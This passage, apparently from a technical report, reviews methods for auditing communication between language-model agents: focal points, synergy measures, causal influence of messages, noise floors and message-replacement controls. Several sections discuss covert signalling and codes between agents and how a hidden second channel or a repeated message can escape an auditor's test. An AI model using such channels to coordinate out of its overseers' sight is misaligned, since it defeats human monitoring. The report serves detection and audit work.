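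On one question, it even seems to have hindered coordination. The options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People scored 1.46 in "pick" and 4.33 in "coordinate", where most chose money. The models scored 2.80 in "pick" and 2.71 in "coordinate", where they most often chose chocolate.

Some of the models' focal points might look to an auditor like a code between agents. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to pick 2000, but models frequently picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. Models also often picked the first option listed. Two agents that both do this will match if they see the list in the same order. A tester can remove this source of agreement by shuffling the options separately for each agent.

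### A guessing game without messages

Similar dispositions are a handicap if the task requires agents to do different things. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten start at 25 and then drop to 12, the sum jumps from 250 to 120, skipping everything in between. Identical agents that mechanically search by halving the range succeed only if the target is divisible by ten.

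Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Control groups got the rules and advice to search by halving. In the second condition, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement it. One agent in this condition chose 8 to "help cover the lower part safely" in case others picked 9 or 10.

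To look for coordination, Riedl split up the information that two agents' current guesses, X₁ and X₂, give about the pair's next guesses, T:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

The unique terms are information that only one of the guesses provides. Redundancy is information that either guess provides on its own, as when both agents copy the same public fact. Synergy is information available only from the two guesses together. For example, the exclusive-or of a message and a coin is pure synergy.

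The games were short, so Riedl reduced each guess to two levels, high and low, to limit the upward bias of the estimates. He then compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which keeps the sum but destroys any stable roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds to break continuity over time.

Synergy was significant at the 5% level in 37% of control groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of the groups told to think about others, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A second measure was how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error. It was indistinguishable from zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third (p ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). The prompts can explain this difference because they were the experimental treatment, but the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit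 the target.

The result for synergy depends on the baseline. Riedl repeated the analysis with three levels instead of two. When he subtracted a linear time trend from each agent's guesses, the control and persona groups showed synergy and the third condition did not (p = 0.99). When he subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that follow the feedback mechanically, only the third condition showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second baseline because it removes everything agents would do by reacting independently to the feedback. His argument is reasonable, but the reversal shows that any conclusion about which groups coordinated depends on how one assumes uncoordinated agents would behave.

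The agents in each group also weren't entirely cut off from each other. Every guess changes the sum, which determines the feedback everyone receives, so the feedback is a narrow channel between agents as well as shared context. Riedl suggests that the agents aligned with this collective signal and did not form separate links with one another. A tester could check whether the channel matters by giving some groups feedback recorded from another group with the same target. Those agents would share an equally informative history, but their guesses could no longer affect each other.

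### Consensus from conversation or from training

Even agents that exchange messages may agree for other reasons. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, first measured how much language models respond to each other's stated opinions. An agent rates a claim from 0 to 100, sees a neighbour's rating, then updates its own. Yang varied the neighbour's rating and calculated the slope of the agent's updated rating against it, which is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's rating. The slope ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

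The neighbour therefore had a causal effect, but hardly a social one. When Yang presented the number without attributing it to another agent, the slopes were almost the same (0.50 compared with 0.47 for DeepSeek, and 0.09 compared with 0.11 for Claude).

Yang then tested whether a group's final consensus came from its members' conversation or from what the model already believed. The method is to vary the group's starting opinions. If m₀ is the average starting opinion and p is the opinion the model gives on its own, the final average should be

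m* = (1 − κ) m₀ + κp

where κ is the weight of the model's prior belief. If κ is 0, the group simply averages its members' starting points. If κ is 1, it ends up at p wherever it began. Claude, asked on its own, rated "the Earth is flat" at about 2. With starting opinions averaging about 48 and κ close to 1, the formula predicts a fall of 46 points, and the observed fall was 46.2.

On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, all four models came close to plain averaging. On whether the Earth is flat, GPT-5.5 fell by 46.1 points, much like Claude, while DeepSeek fell by 18.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.2. Agreement among Claude agents that the Earth is not flat is therefore poor evidence that they persuaded each other, whereas agreement among Gemini agents depends on the opinions they started with.

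Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the share of the Earth's surface that is water (about 71%), because 2 is so near the end that ratings there can hardly move except upwards. Groups of Qwen3.7-Max agents converged on the same value whether they started at 15 or 90, so closeness to the end of the scale can't explain the effect.

Influence between two agents also predicted group behaviour poorly. DeepSeek responded most to a single neighbour, but its agents' opinions stayed far apart in groups of six that argued in free text. Claude and GPT-5.5 responded least, yet their groups converged. A separate measure of how far a model moves towards a whole group was a better predictor, correlating at −0.70 with the final spread of opinion across sixteen models. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) likewise reports that averaging models predict single steps reasonably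 well but are wrong about where the group ends up. Testers therefore have to measure influence in the setting they care about.

A similar dispute concerns naming games, in which agents repeatedly meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. Barrie and Törnberg argue that language models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result that everyone converges. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that an agent that recognises the game still can't know which name will win, because the names are equally good. They also report that small committed minorities could overturn an established name, which shouldn't happen if the agents were following a fixed script.

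The minority experiment is good evidence that the agents influence each other, but weaker evidence against shared dispositions. Some names won more often than others even though single agents had shown no initial preference, and the size and direction of this bias depended on the model. Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute the bias to interaction and memory. Copies of one model could also share a tendency that appears only after a few rounds, in which case interaction and shared dispositions would each explain part of the bias.

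### Numbers that both agents could have read in the prompt

The number-exchange experiments in *When Numbers Start Talking* are a harder case because the messages have no obvious meaning. Pairs of GPT-4o agents, each with a cooperative or selfish personality, played one of four games, either once or for ten rounds. In the main condition, the researchers told them to communicate by sending ten numbers per round. Other pairs exchanged ordinary text, received no messages, produced numbers without being told to communicate, or got numbers from a random generator.

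Numbers that agents sent to communicate were much less random than numbers they produced without being told to communicate. On an entropy scale where 1 is completely random, decimal messages in one-shot games scored between 0.39 and 0.54, compared with about 0.96 for the other numbers. The researchers interpret this structure as a sign of covert signalling.

Shared priors could produce the same structure. In the Harmony game, where each player gets 5 if both cooperate, the number 5 made up 65.1% of the one-shot messages and 83.4% of those in repeated games. In Stag Hunt, the most common number was 4, also in that game's payoff table. Both agents' prompts included their game's table. An agent told to send numbers with no agreed meaning may well copy the most prominent ones it can see, and its partner, another copy of GPT-4o, would probably find the same ones prominent.

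The baselines don't rule out this explanation. Random numbers test the effect of having digits in the prompt, but they rarely resemble what the receiver would have written itself, so some testers use self-generated messages as replacements. Removing the instruction to communicate changes the task as well as the numbers. The researchers report no test in which a receiver gets numbers from a different pair playing the same game with the same personalities.

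Behaviour also changed little. The researchers compared how cooperation developed over ten rounds in each condition with how it developed when agents talked in plain English. The correlation was 0.486 with decimal messages and 0.435 with no messages. The experiment shows that the instruction to communicate changes what agents write, but not whether the partner learns anything from those messages beyond what the prompt already supplied.

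### Designs that control for shared context

The simplest control is to run the same agents with the channel closed. Independent copies often agree more than one would guess. If a model chooses one option 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two copies sampling separately will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of runs, so an observed agreement of 70% would be unremarkable. But equal success with and without messages doesn't prove that the messages did nothing, because agents may rely on messages when available and fall back on focal points otherwise. Closing one channel may also leave others open, as the feedback in Riedl's game illustrates.

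Pairing models from different developers rules out identical weights as the explanation for coordination. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group, so this control matters. It only partly rules out shared training data, since developers use much of the same text and sometimes train on each other's outputs. If agreement falls, the new partner may lack the old one's dispositions, or it may be unable to read a real code. Outsider comparisons examine the second possibility directly.

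Shuffling partners leaves both the weights and the prompts unchanged. The tester collects many runs with the same context, pairs the sender from one run with the receiver from another, and checks whether real pairs match better than shuffled ones. This would control for the payoff table, because every sender in the same game has read the same one. It does not control for anything that only the real partners shared, such as an outdated search result or a server fault. The test is harder to apply to repeated games, because each pair builds up its own history and soon no other pair has quite the same context.

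Conditioning on logged context means comparing only runs in which everything in the log is the same. Language models suit this method because a tester can restore a saved context and sample from it again. If two agents sample independently and the log contains everything they share, their choices should be independent within each context. A remaining correlation suggests that one agent sent the other a message or that the log is missing something they share.

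Gaps in the records can mislead an investigator. Suppose the theatre company's records list only half of the days with spoiled food. On the days without such a record, the two actors are still ill together about 4.5 times as often as expected by chance, and an investigator who trusted the records might conclude that one was infecting the other. Conditioning can also hide a real message, as recording the coin would in world 3, or create a correlation. In Riedl's game, a tester who looked only at winning rounds would find that high guesses go with low ones, because the guesses have to add up to the target.

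Context that nobody logged is therefore the main weakness of any method based on matching or conditioning. Randomisation avoids it. The tester first fixes all the shared context, then tosses a coin and shows the result X only to the sender. Neither the prompt nor the training data can contain the result, whether or not anybody wrote them down. If nothing passes from the sender to the receiver, the receiver's action A must satisfy

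P(A = 1 | X = 1) = P(A = 1 | X = 0)

If there are 100 runs for each result and the receiver chooses action 1 about half the time, the difference between the two observed frequencies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A gap of 30 points would be convincing, but testing a gap of 5 would take many more runs.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared 244 pairs of runs that were meant to differ only in a private variable. A classifier tried to tell the two runs in each pair apart from 33 features of the agents' behaviour. It was right 56.6% of the time at an intermediate horizon, far above what shuffled labels produced, and close to 50% at a shorter and a longer one. The researchers traced this apparent leak to the way they had built the data set. Shuffling the labels had ruled out chance, but the two sets of runs could still have differed in ways unrelated to the private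 variable. The paper says a definitive test would need to generate the runs in random order or repeat each scenario several times.

Even a test with a properly randomised coin can show only that information reached the receiver. The information may have travelled in the text, in the timing of a reply or in a shared file that the tester forgot, and the sender may have leaked it unintentionally. A null result is also limited, because agents that take turns by the clock don't need to mention the coin and may have a channel that they didn't use during the test. The tester should therefore choose a private variable that would help the receiver with its task.

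## The causal influence of a message on its receiver

To find out whether a particular message affects its receiver, the tester has to change that message, keep everything else the receiver sees the same, and compare what the receiver does in the two cases.

### Positive listening

Lowe and colleagues define *positive listening* by comparing a message with a blank. A receiver listens if at least one message from another agent makes its expected behaviour differ from what it would be after a message of all zeros:

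‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π is the receiver's policy, which gives the probability of each action, and o is everything the receiver observes apart from the message. The bars denote the distance between expected trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that follow. As Lowe and colleagues admit, this test is very loose, and most agents that can receive messages will pass it to some degree.

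In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) say that an agent listens with *sensitivity* s if at least s alternative messages would have made it behave differently. Take a night guard who knows 20 words but reacts only to "fire". When somebody shouts "fire", any of the other 19 words would have changed what he does, so his sensitivity is 19. When somebody says "hello", it is 1, because only "fire" would have changed what he does. Sensitivity doesn't measure how much his behaviour would change, or how often anybody shouts "fire".

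### Calculating the influence

Lowe and colleagues' *causal influence of communication*, or CIC, takes both into account. If the set of possible messages is small, the calculation has six steps:

1. Draw a situation, such as a pair of payoff tables, and fix everything the receiver observes except the message.
2. Set the message to each possible value m in turn, and record the receiver's probability p(a | do(m)) of each action a.
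3. Find the probability p(m) that the sender would send each message.
4. Average the action probabilities over the messages, using p(m) as weights. This gives the receiver's average policy, p(a).
5. Calculate Σ p(m) Σ p(a | do(m)) log [ p(a | do(m)) / p(a) ], where the outer sum covers the messages and the inner sum covers the actions.
6. Repeat this for many situations and take the mean.

Step 5 uses the formula for mutual information, but the action probabilities come from interventions in one situation at a time. The receiver in world 1 looks only at the public coin, so it scores 0. The exclusive-or receiver scores one bit. Instantaneous coordination misses this receiver because that measure pools all rounds.

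Suppose the sender is equally likely to send either of two messages, and the receiver raises its price with probability 0.2 after one and 0.8 after the other. On average it raises the price half the time, so the entropy of its action is 1 bit. After either message, the entropy is 0.722 bits. The CIC is the difference, 0.278 bits.

If the sender instead chose the second message 99% of the time, CIC would fall to 0.012 bits, although the receiver would react to each message as before. CIC therefore measures the influence of the sender's usual messages, which may be far less than the influence the sender could have.

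This makes the choice of p(m) important. Lowe and colleagues' algorithm uses the probability that the sender would send m given what the sender observes. But in worlds 2 and 3, a sender that sees heads always sends 1. The average policy is then the policy after message 1, so the CIC is zero, even though flipping the message flips the action. Jaques and colleagues' *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead conditions these probabilities on what the receiver observes. The receiver can't see the coin, so each message has a probability of one half, and the CIC is one bit.

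The receiver's memory also has to stay fixed, because an earlier event that the receiver remembers could otherwise explain both the message and the action. Jaques and colleagues' agents carried an internal state from one step to the next, so the researchers conditioned on that state as well as on what the agent could see at that step. For a language model, most of this memory is in the prompt, which is easier to save and restore.

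However, nobody can list all the messages that a language model might receive. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few from the sender's policy. Denamganaï does this with four alternative messages per turn and averages the replies to estimate the receiver's average policy. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) tests one message at a time by rerunning the receiver with the task and the earlier conversation fixed. It computes the probability of each candidate answer from the model's token probabilities instead of estimating it from sampled replies. It also checks whether the message corrected the receiver's answer or reinforced an error that both agents shared, since a measure of influence alone would treat these cases alike.

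### Total variation and the noise floor

A simpler way to compare two action distributions p and q is their *total variation distance*:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The total variation distance between the receiver's action distributions under two messages is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. For a receiver that raises its price with probability 0.2 after one message and 0.8 after the other, the distance is ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the tester is equally likely to set either message, an onlooker who sees only the action can guess the message correctly at most (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the time. The distance from either distribution to the receiver's average policy is only 0.3, so testers need to say which comparison they are reporting.

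CIC uses a different measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

The measure compares the policy after each message, p, with the average policy, q. This works if the tester knows the exact probabilities. If the tester has only a few sampled replies to each of two messages and compares them directly, the estimate can be infinite. This happens when an action occurs after the first message but never after the second, because its estimated probability after the second is then 0. Denamganaï chose total variation for this reason.

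The Kullback-Leibler divergence is more sensitive than the total variation distance to changes in rare actions. Suppose a message raises the probability that an agent deletes a database from 0.1% to 2%. The total variation distance is 0.019, the same as for a shift from 50% to 51.9% in an everyday choice, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is more than 50 times larger for the deletion. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities and worries about rare disasters should probably prefer the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

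Sampled replies also differ by chance. If a receiver ignores its messages and picks between two actions with a coin toss, the distance between two sets of five replies will average about 0.25. In 11% of such comparisons it will be 0.6 or more, as large as the real effect in the pricing example.

Averaging over more turns doesn't remove this *noise floor*, because every comparison is biased upwards. Collecting more replies per message lowers it slowly. For this receiver, the floor falls from about 0.13 with 20 replies to each message to about 0.06 with 100.

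Denamganaï estimates the floor by drawing two separate sets of replies to the unchanged message and measuring the distance between them. Subtracting this floor is correct if the message has no effect, but it overcorrects when the effect is strong. With five replies per message, the raw distance for the pricing receiver averages 0.60, which is already correct because chance rarely reverses such a large gap. Two sets of replies to the same message would differ by about 0.19 on average, so subtracting the floor would lower the figure to 0.41.

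### Reading published values

One might expect a published CIC of zero to mean no influence, but Lowe and colleagues' values have a different starting point. They tested their matrix-game agents in 1,000 games of each size:

| Actions | Possible messages | Average CIC | Value with no influence | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.408 | 1.386 (ln 4) | 0.022 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.797 | 1.792 (ln 6) | 0.005 |
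| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 (ln 10) | 0.000 |

Only the excess over the floor is informative, and it shrinks to nothing as the game gets larger, even though the averages rise. Each floor equals the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains why, and their printed formula would give 0 for a message without influence. A possible but unconfirmed cause is an extra division by the number of messages when calculating p(a), which would add exactly this amount.

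Senders that always sent the same message in a given situation would also have produced a low excess, as explained above. That probably isn't what happened here, because the entropy of the messages in a given game averaged between 0.86 and 1.12 nats.

Lowe and colleagues counted a message as having practically no effect if the CIC was within 2% of the floor, a tolerance of 0.028 nats in the smallest games. If that is a true excess, the tolerance is larger than it seems, because a receiver that chose an action with probability 0.39 after one of two equally likely messages and 0.61 after the other would fall within it. The conclusion that most messages had little influence still holds because the average excess is so small, but messages may have had a modest effect in some of the "no effect" games.

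Other papers use the same names for different scales or methods. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, describe a CIC of 1.0 as a sign of extreme sensitivity to messages, but 1.0 is below every floor in the table. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports "positive listening" without changing any messages. The researchers train a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives and treat higher accuracy as stronger listening, so World 1 would get a perfect score.

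### Rewarding influence

Some early work trained agents to influence each other as well as measuring that influence. Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others, in addition to, or sometimes instead of, giving them the game's reward. The influence reward was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between another agent's policy, given the first agent's latest action, and that other agent's average policy. The researchers report that other measures of difference worked about as well.

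In one of their games, agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Most agents wandered around while waiting for apples to appear, but an agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple could infer from this movement that there was one, and changed its plans. When the agent stayed still, another one that had been cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. The researchers compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees.

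These movements were probably signals by this report's definitions, because training had rewarded their effect on other agents. The interpretation that they formed a code is less certain than the finding that they had influence, because it comes from watching recordings of the trained agents.

Influence can also come from actions that don't communicate anything. In another test, one agent was stuck in a box that only the other could open. Ordinary agents learned to eat apples and never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of games. Opening the box greatly changes what the trapped agent does, but it does this by physically freeing the agent, not by sending it a signal.

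Jaques and colleagues then gave the agents a separate channel for symbols and rewarded influential messages. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Messages and the receivers' next actions were strongly related at those moments, but not over the game as a whole. An auditor who reports only an average may therefore miss a few very important messages.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve the earlier problem that agents often never start to communicate. A receiver has no reason to listen to random messages, and a sender has no reason to send useful ones if the receiver isn't listening. The researchers added two training incentives. One encouraged senders to use different messages in different situations. The other encouraged receivers to act differently depending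 on the messages, as measured by twice the total variation distance between the receiver's policy with its messages and an estimate of its policy without them.

They tested these incentives on two tasks, with 50 training runs for each setting. In the first, the sender sees one handwritten digit, the receiver sees another, and the receiver has to give their sum. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but only the other can reach it. The share of runs in which useful communication developed was:

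| Training incentive | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Rewarding the sender for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done, succeeded in none of the 50 runs of the digit task and didn't significantly help in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues suggest this is because the message that most influences a given receiver doesn't depend on what the sender sees. For example, someone who shouts "fire" at random will have a lot of influence, at least for a while, without giving anyone any information.

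An intervention on the trained Treasure Hunt agents replaced every message after the first 100 time steps with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the receiver then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were genuine. This is much better evidence of listening than the correlation between symbols and tunnels, and it measures the receiver's behavior over many steps.

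Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky object to training receivers to react to messages. People constantly take in new information but seldom change what they are doing right away. An agent pressured to respond to every message may learn to treat messages as commands rather than as information.

These studies trained small networks from scratch, and much of the effort went into getting them to communicate at all. Language models can read each other's messages from the start, so the training methods are now mainly of historical interest.

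### Influence that the test misses

#### A second channel

A message can seem to have no influence because the receiver can get the same information elsewhere. Suppose a seller texts the agreed price to its partner and also enters it in a shared spreadsheet. If the two disagree, the partner trusts the spreadsheet. Changing the text alone never changes the partner's price, so the CIC of the text is zero. An auditor might conclude that the text is harmless and close only the spreadsheet, but the partner would then follow the text.

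To detect whether a second channel is hiding a message's influence, the tester has to change both channels together, then test each with the other closed. This works only for channels the tester knows about. A causal influence of communication (CIC) of zero shows that a message made no difference given everything else the receiver had, but not that the receiver can't use it.

Senders may also repeat themselves. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem in the written reasoning of a single language model. If the experimenters delete a sentence, the model may well make the same point again later. They therefore count how many times they have to resample the text before the content disappears, and measure its effect on the outcome only when it is absent. A tester who replaces a message should likewise check whether the sender repeats it later.

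#### Delayed effects

One-step CIC measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next action. In Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky's game, the receiver has to choose between two corridors, one of which contains a flag, and the sender can see the whole map. If the sender reveals the right corridor early, the receiver may not do anything differently until it reaches the fork. The one-step CIC would then be zero, even though the message decides the game.

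Eccles and colleagues extend CIC by comparing the receiver's policy given all earlier messages with its policy given none of them. This captures delayed effects but doesn't show which message caused them. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates a single message. The researchers force a misunderstanding between two agents, then let the sender produce its next message normally. They deliver that message, drop it, or swap it for one the same sender produced at the same point in the next game. Only the receiver's copy changes, so the sender still remembers sending the original. They score the agents from the first step the message could affect until the end of the game.

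Silencing the sender from that point onwards would mix the value of one message with the value of every later one, according to the paper.

A test can also vary when the messages arrive. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, the agents either exchange messages four times before the receiver decides, or work on their private evidence alone and exchange messages once at the end. The comparison can show whether repeated exchange adds anything to a single late message, although it changes the number of messages as well as their timing.

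In longer tests, small random differences accumulate and raise the noise floor, so two runs with identical messages may look quite different after 20 steps. The sender may also notice that the receiver is behaving differently and change its later messages in response. The final difference then includes the effects of those later messages, and the tester has to decide whether to count them.

#### Unfaithful replays

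Testers often work from logs of finished runs. They give the model the receiver's old prompt with one message changed and observe how it responds. If the replayed receiver doesn't behave like the original, the test measures the message's influence on a different agent from the one in the run. The two can differ if the developer has since updated the model, the log omits hidden reasoning or the contents of a shared file, or the sampling settings have changed.

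As a check, Denamganaï replayed prompts with nothing changed. The receiver's most frequent reply matched the logged action in 66 of 79 turns (84%) in an earlier set of simulated markets and in 141 of 154 (92%) in a later one. Both figures are well above the 60% minimum he had set in advance.

A match rate can be misleading. A receiver that chooses evenly between two actions will match its log only about half the time, even if the replay is perfect. A receiver that nearly always does the same thing will match its log even if the replay has lost the part of its memory that makes a particular message important. Comparing whole distributions would be more informative, by sampling the receiver several times during the original run and again during the replay. Most logs contain only one action per turn, so the extra sampling has to be planned before the run starts.

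Even with a faithful replay, weak influence can have more than one explanation. Denamganaï notes that in a market, where sellers compete, a receiver may understand a message but ignore it because it doesn't trust the sender.

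## Choosing what to replace a message with

The choice of replacement affects what a test can show. Suppose a lab agent reads a patient's blood tests and sends a note to a treatment agent. If the treatment agent chooses another drug when the note is missing, it may have been relying on the test results, or it may just behave oddly without a note. Substituting a note about a different patient helps to tell these explanations apart.

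| Replacement | In the example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The note is missing | Does it matter that a message arrives? |
| Blank or random noise | The note contains only zeros or random characters | Does anything in this channel reach the receiver? |
| Message from another case | The note is about another patient | Does it matter that the content is about this case? |
| Resample | The lab agent writes a second note about the same tests | Does it matter which of its possible messages the sender happened to send? |
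| Self-generated message | The treatment agent writes its own note | Does a separate sender add anything? |
| Targeted swap | The same note has one test result changed | Does the receiver follow the new content? |

Testers can also paraphrase a message, mainly to look for codes hidden in its wording.

### Blank and random messages

A blank seems like the natural replacement, but neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input. Take a receiver that approves a loan whenever

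rating + 3m − 3

is greater than zero, where m is the message. If m was 1 throughout training, the last two terms always cancelled, and the decision depended only on the applicant's rating. The message never varied, so it carried no information. Setting it to 0 nevertheless lowers every score by 3, and the receiver starts to reject good applicants.

Lowe and colleagues warn about this problem, although their definition of positive listening compares a message with a vector of zeros and would count this receiver as listening. They recommend testing whether communication helps by training agents from scratch with and without a channel, instead of removing the channel from agents trained with one. But an auditor usually can't retrain a commercial language model, and agents trained without a channel may learn to coordinate some other way.

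Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, show that replacing a message with a blank one can be misleading. They tested LatentMAS, a system introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). As a language model reads text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them to produce later tokens. LatentMAS passes this store, the *KV cache*, from the sender to the receiver, which then continues roughly as if it had done the sender's reading and thinking itself. A zeroed cache keeps its length, so the blank positions still take up a share of the receiver's attention.

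The figures below are the receiver's accuracy in percent. Each comes from 500 questions and five runs, and the noise had the same mean and spread as the real cache.

| Model and task | Right message | Another question's message | Zeros | Noise | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 1.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science (ARC-Challenge) | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 95.6 |
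| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 0.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exams (MedQA) | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.2 | 80.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – |

Replacing the message with zeros left Nemo almost unable to solve mathematics problems, hardly affected Qwen3-8B on the same problems, and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on science questions by 7.5 points. For Nemo, a message from another problem worked as well as the original, so there is no sign that the receiver used what the message contained about the problem at hand. An auditor who tested only Nemo, and only with zeros, would miss this and conclude that the message raised accuracy by 78 points.

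Replacing messages with noise reduced accuracy to almost zero in every case. This result also provides no information about the messages' content, but it is a useful check on the test setup. If noise had made no difference, the receiver might have been ignoring the channel, or the tester's software might have failed to deliver the replacement.

Text messages are easier to remove because language models are trained on plenty of prompts without a colleague's note. The rest of the prompt still has to make sense, though. An instruction to follow the plan below may confuse the receiver too if the plan has been removed.

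### Splitting the effect of a message

Leaving the message out avoids the blank positions, but the receiver still loses the content, some extra material to process, and perhaps a hint about the form its answer should take, all at once. Zhang and Emu, who also studied LatentMAS, therefore compared four settings: the real message, no message, a message about another problem, and a message that the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation. The other problem came from the same test set, and its message was about as long as the real one.

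They measured positive signalling, and they measured positive listening as the difference between the receiver's predictions with the real message and with none. Their other three measures were:

- *Causal influence of communication* is the difference between its predictions with the real message and with another problem's message.
- *Content-attributable gain* is the accuracy with the real message minus the accuracy with another problem's message.
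- The *self-substitution gap* is the accuracy with the real message minus the accuracy with the self-generated one.

Their causal influence compares two particular messages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and always finite relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Lowe and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity.

The accuracy figures satisfy a simple identity:

(real − none) = (other − none) + (real − other)

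The overall effect of a message is thus the effect of getting another problem's message plus the effect of having the right content. This is always true because the accuracy with the other problem's message cancels out when the two are added, so it doesn't imply that the two effects have separate causes inside the model.

Zhang and Emu gave the receiver four different wrong messages for each problem and averaged the results. In percentage points, they found:

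| Task and model | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Other-example effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
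| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the 4B model on GSM8K, the two components nearly cancel out, but both 95% intervals exclude zero. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same model kept more than half of its 15-point gain when the message was about a different problem. The interval for the content effect on MATH-500 runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the content probably helped, but it is unclear how much.

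The evidence for the 8B model is weaker. On MATH-500, the 10-point gain is a net difference of four problems out of 40, and the interval for the content effect includes zero. The ARC-Challenge intervals include zero for both models. Zhang and Emu also tested whether any effect was small enough to ignore, which they defined as less than 1 point in either direction. None of the intervals they plot for GSM8K and MATH-500 fits within that range, so even the small estimates don't show that content was unimportant.

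Messages that changed the receiver's predictions more did not reliably change its accuracy more. On MATH-500, messages improved accuracy even in runs where they hardly changed the probabilities for the first token of the reply. On the easier tasks, those probabilities sometimes changed a great deal without any overall benefit. To find out whether a message helps its receiver, an auditor therefore has to measure success at the task as well as the message's influence on predictions.

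#### Messages from the receiver itself

A receiver can do better with the sender's message than with another problem's message even if it doesn't need a separate sender. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message than with another problem's message, but 2.00 points lower than with a message it had generated itself. The interval for the second difference includes zero, so there is no evidence that a separate sender helped.

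*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* gives a reason to expect this. In a four-agent system, hidden states contained information about whether an answer was correct, but a single model working alone had just as much of this information in its hidden states. A message may therefore score well on positive signalling even if the receiver could have worked out everything in it.

An apparent counterexample is the 8B model on MATH-500, where the sender's message beat the self-generated one by 10.00 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Most of this advantage can't have come from the sender's insight into the problem at hand, because the sender's messages about *other* problems also beat the self-generated one, by about 8 points, and the self-generated one was no better than no message. The advantage could have come from the sender's different instructions or from the form of its messages.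 With only 40 problems, it could also be partly luck.

### A larger audit of the same system

Cheng and colleagues compared right and wrong messages on a larger scale, with 500 problems and five runs. Their figures for GSM8K can be split in the same way:

- Qwen3-4B: −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52
- Qwen3-8B: +0.64 = +0.64 + 0.00

The pattern for the 4B model is the same as in the smaller audit, though the effects are weaker. The content effect is 1.52 points, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 2.72 when both problems and runs are resampled. For the 8B model, the 90% interval for the content effect runs from −0.98 to +0.98, so the −2.29 that Zhang and Emu found was probably noise. However, the two audits used different sets of problems, and other settings may have differed.

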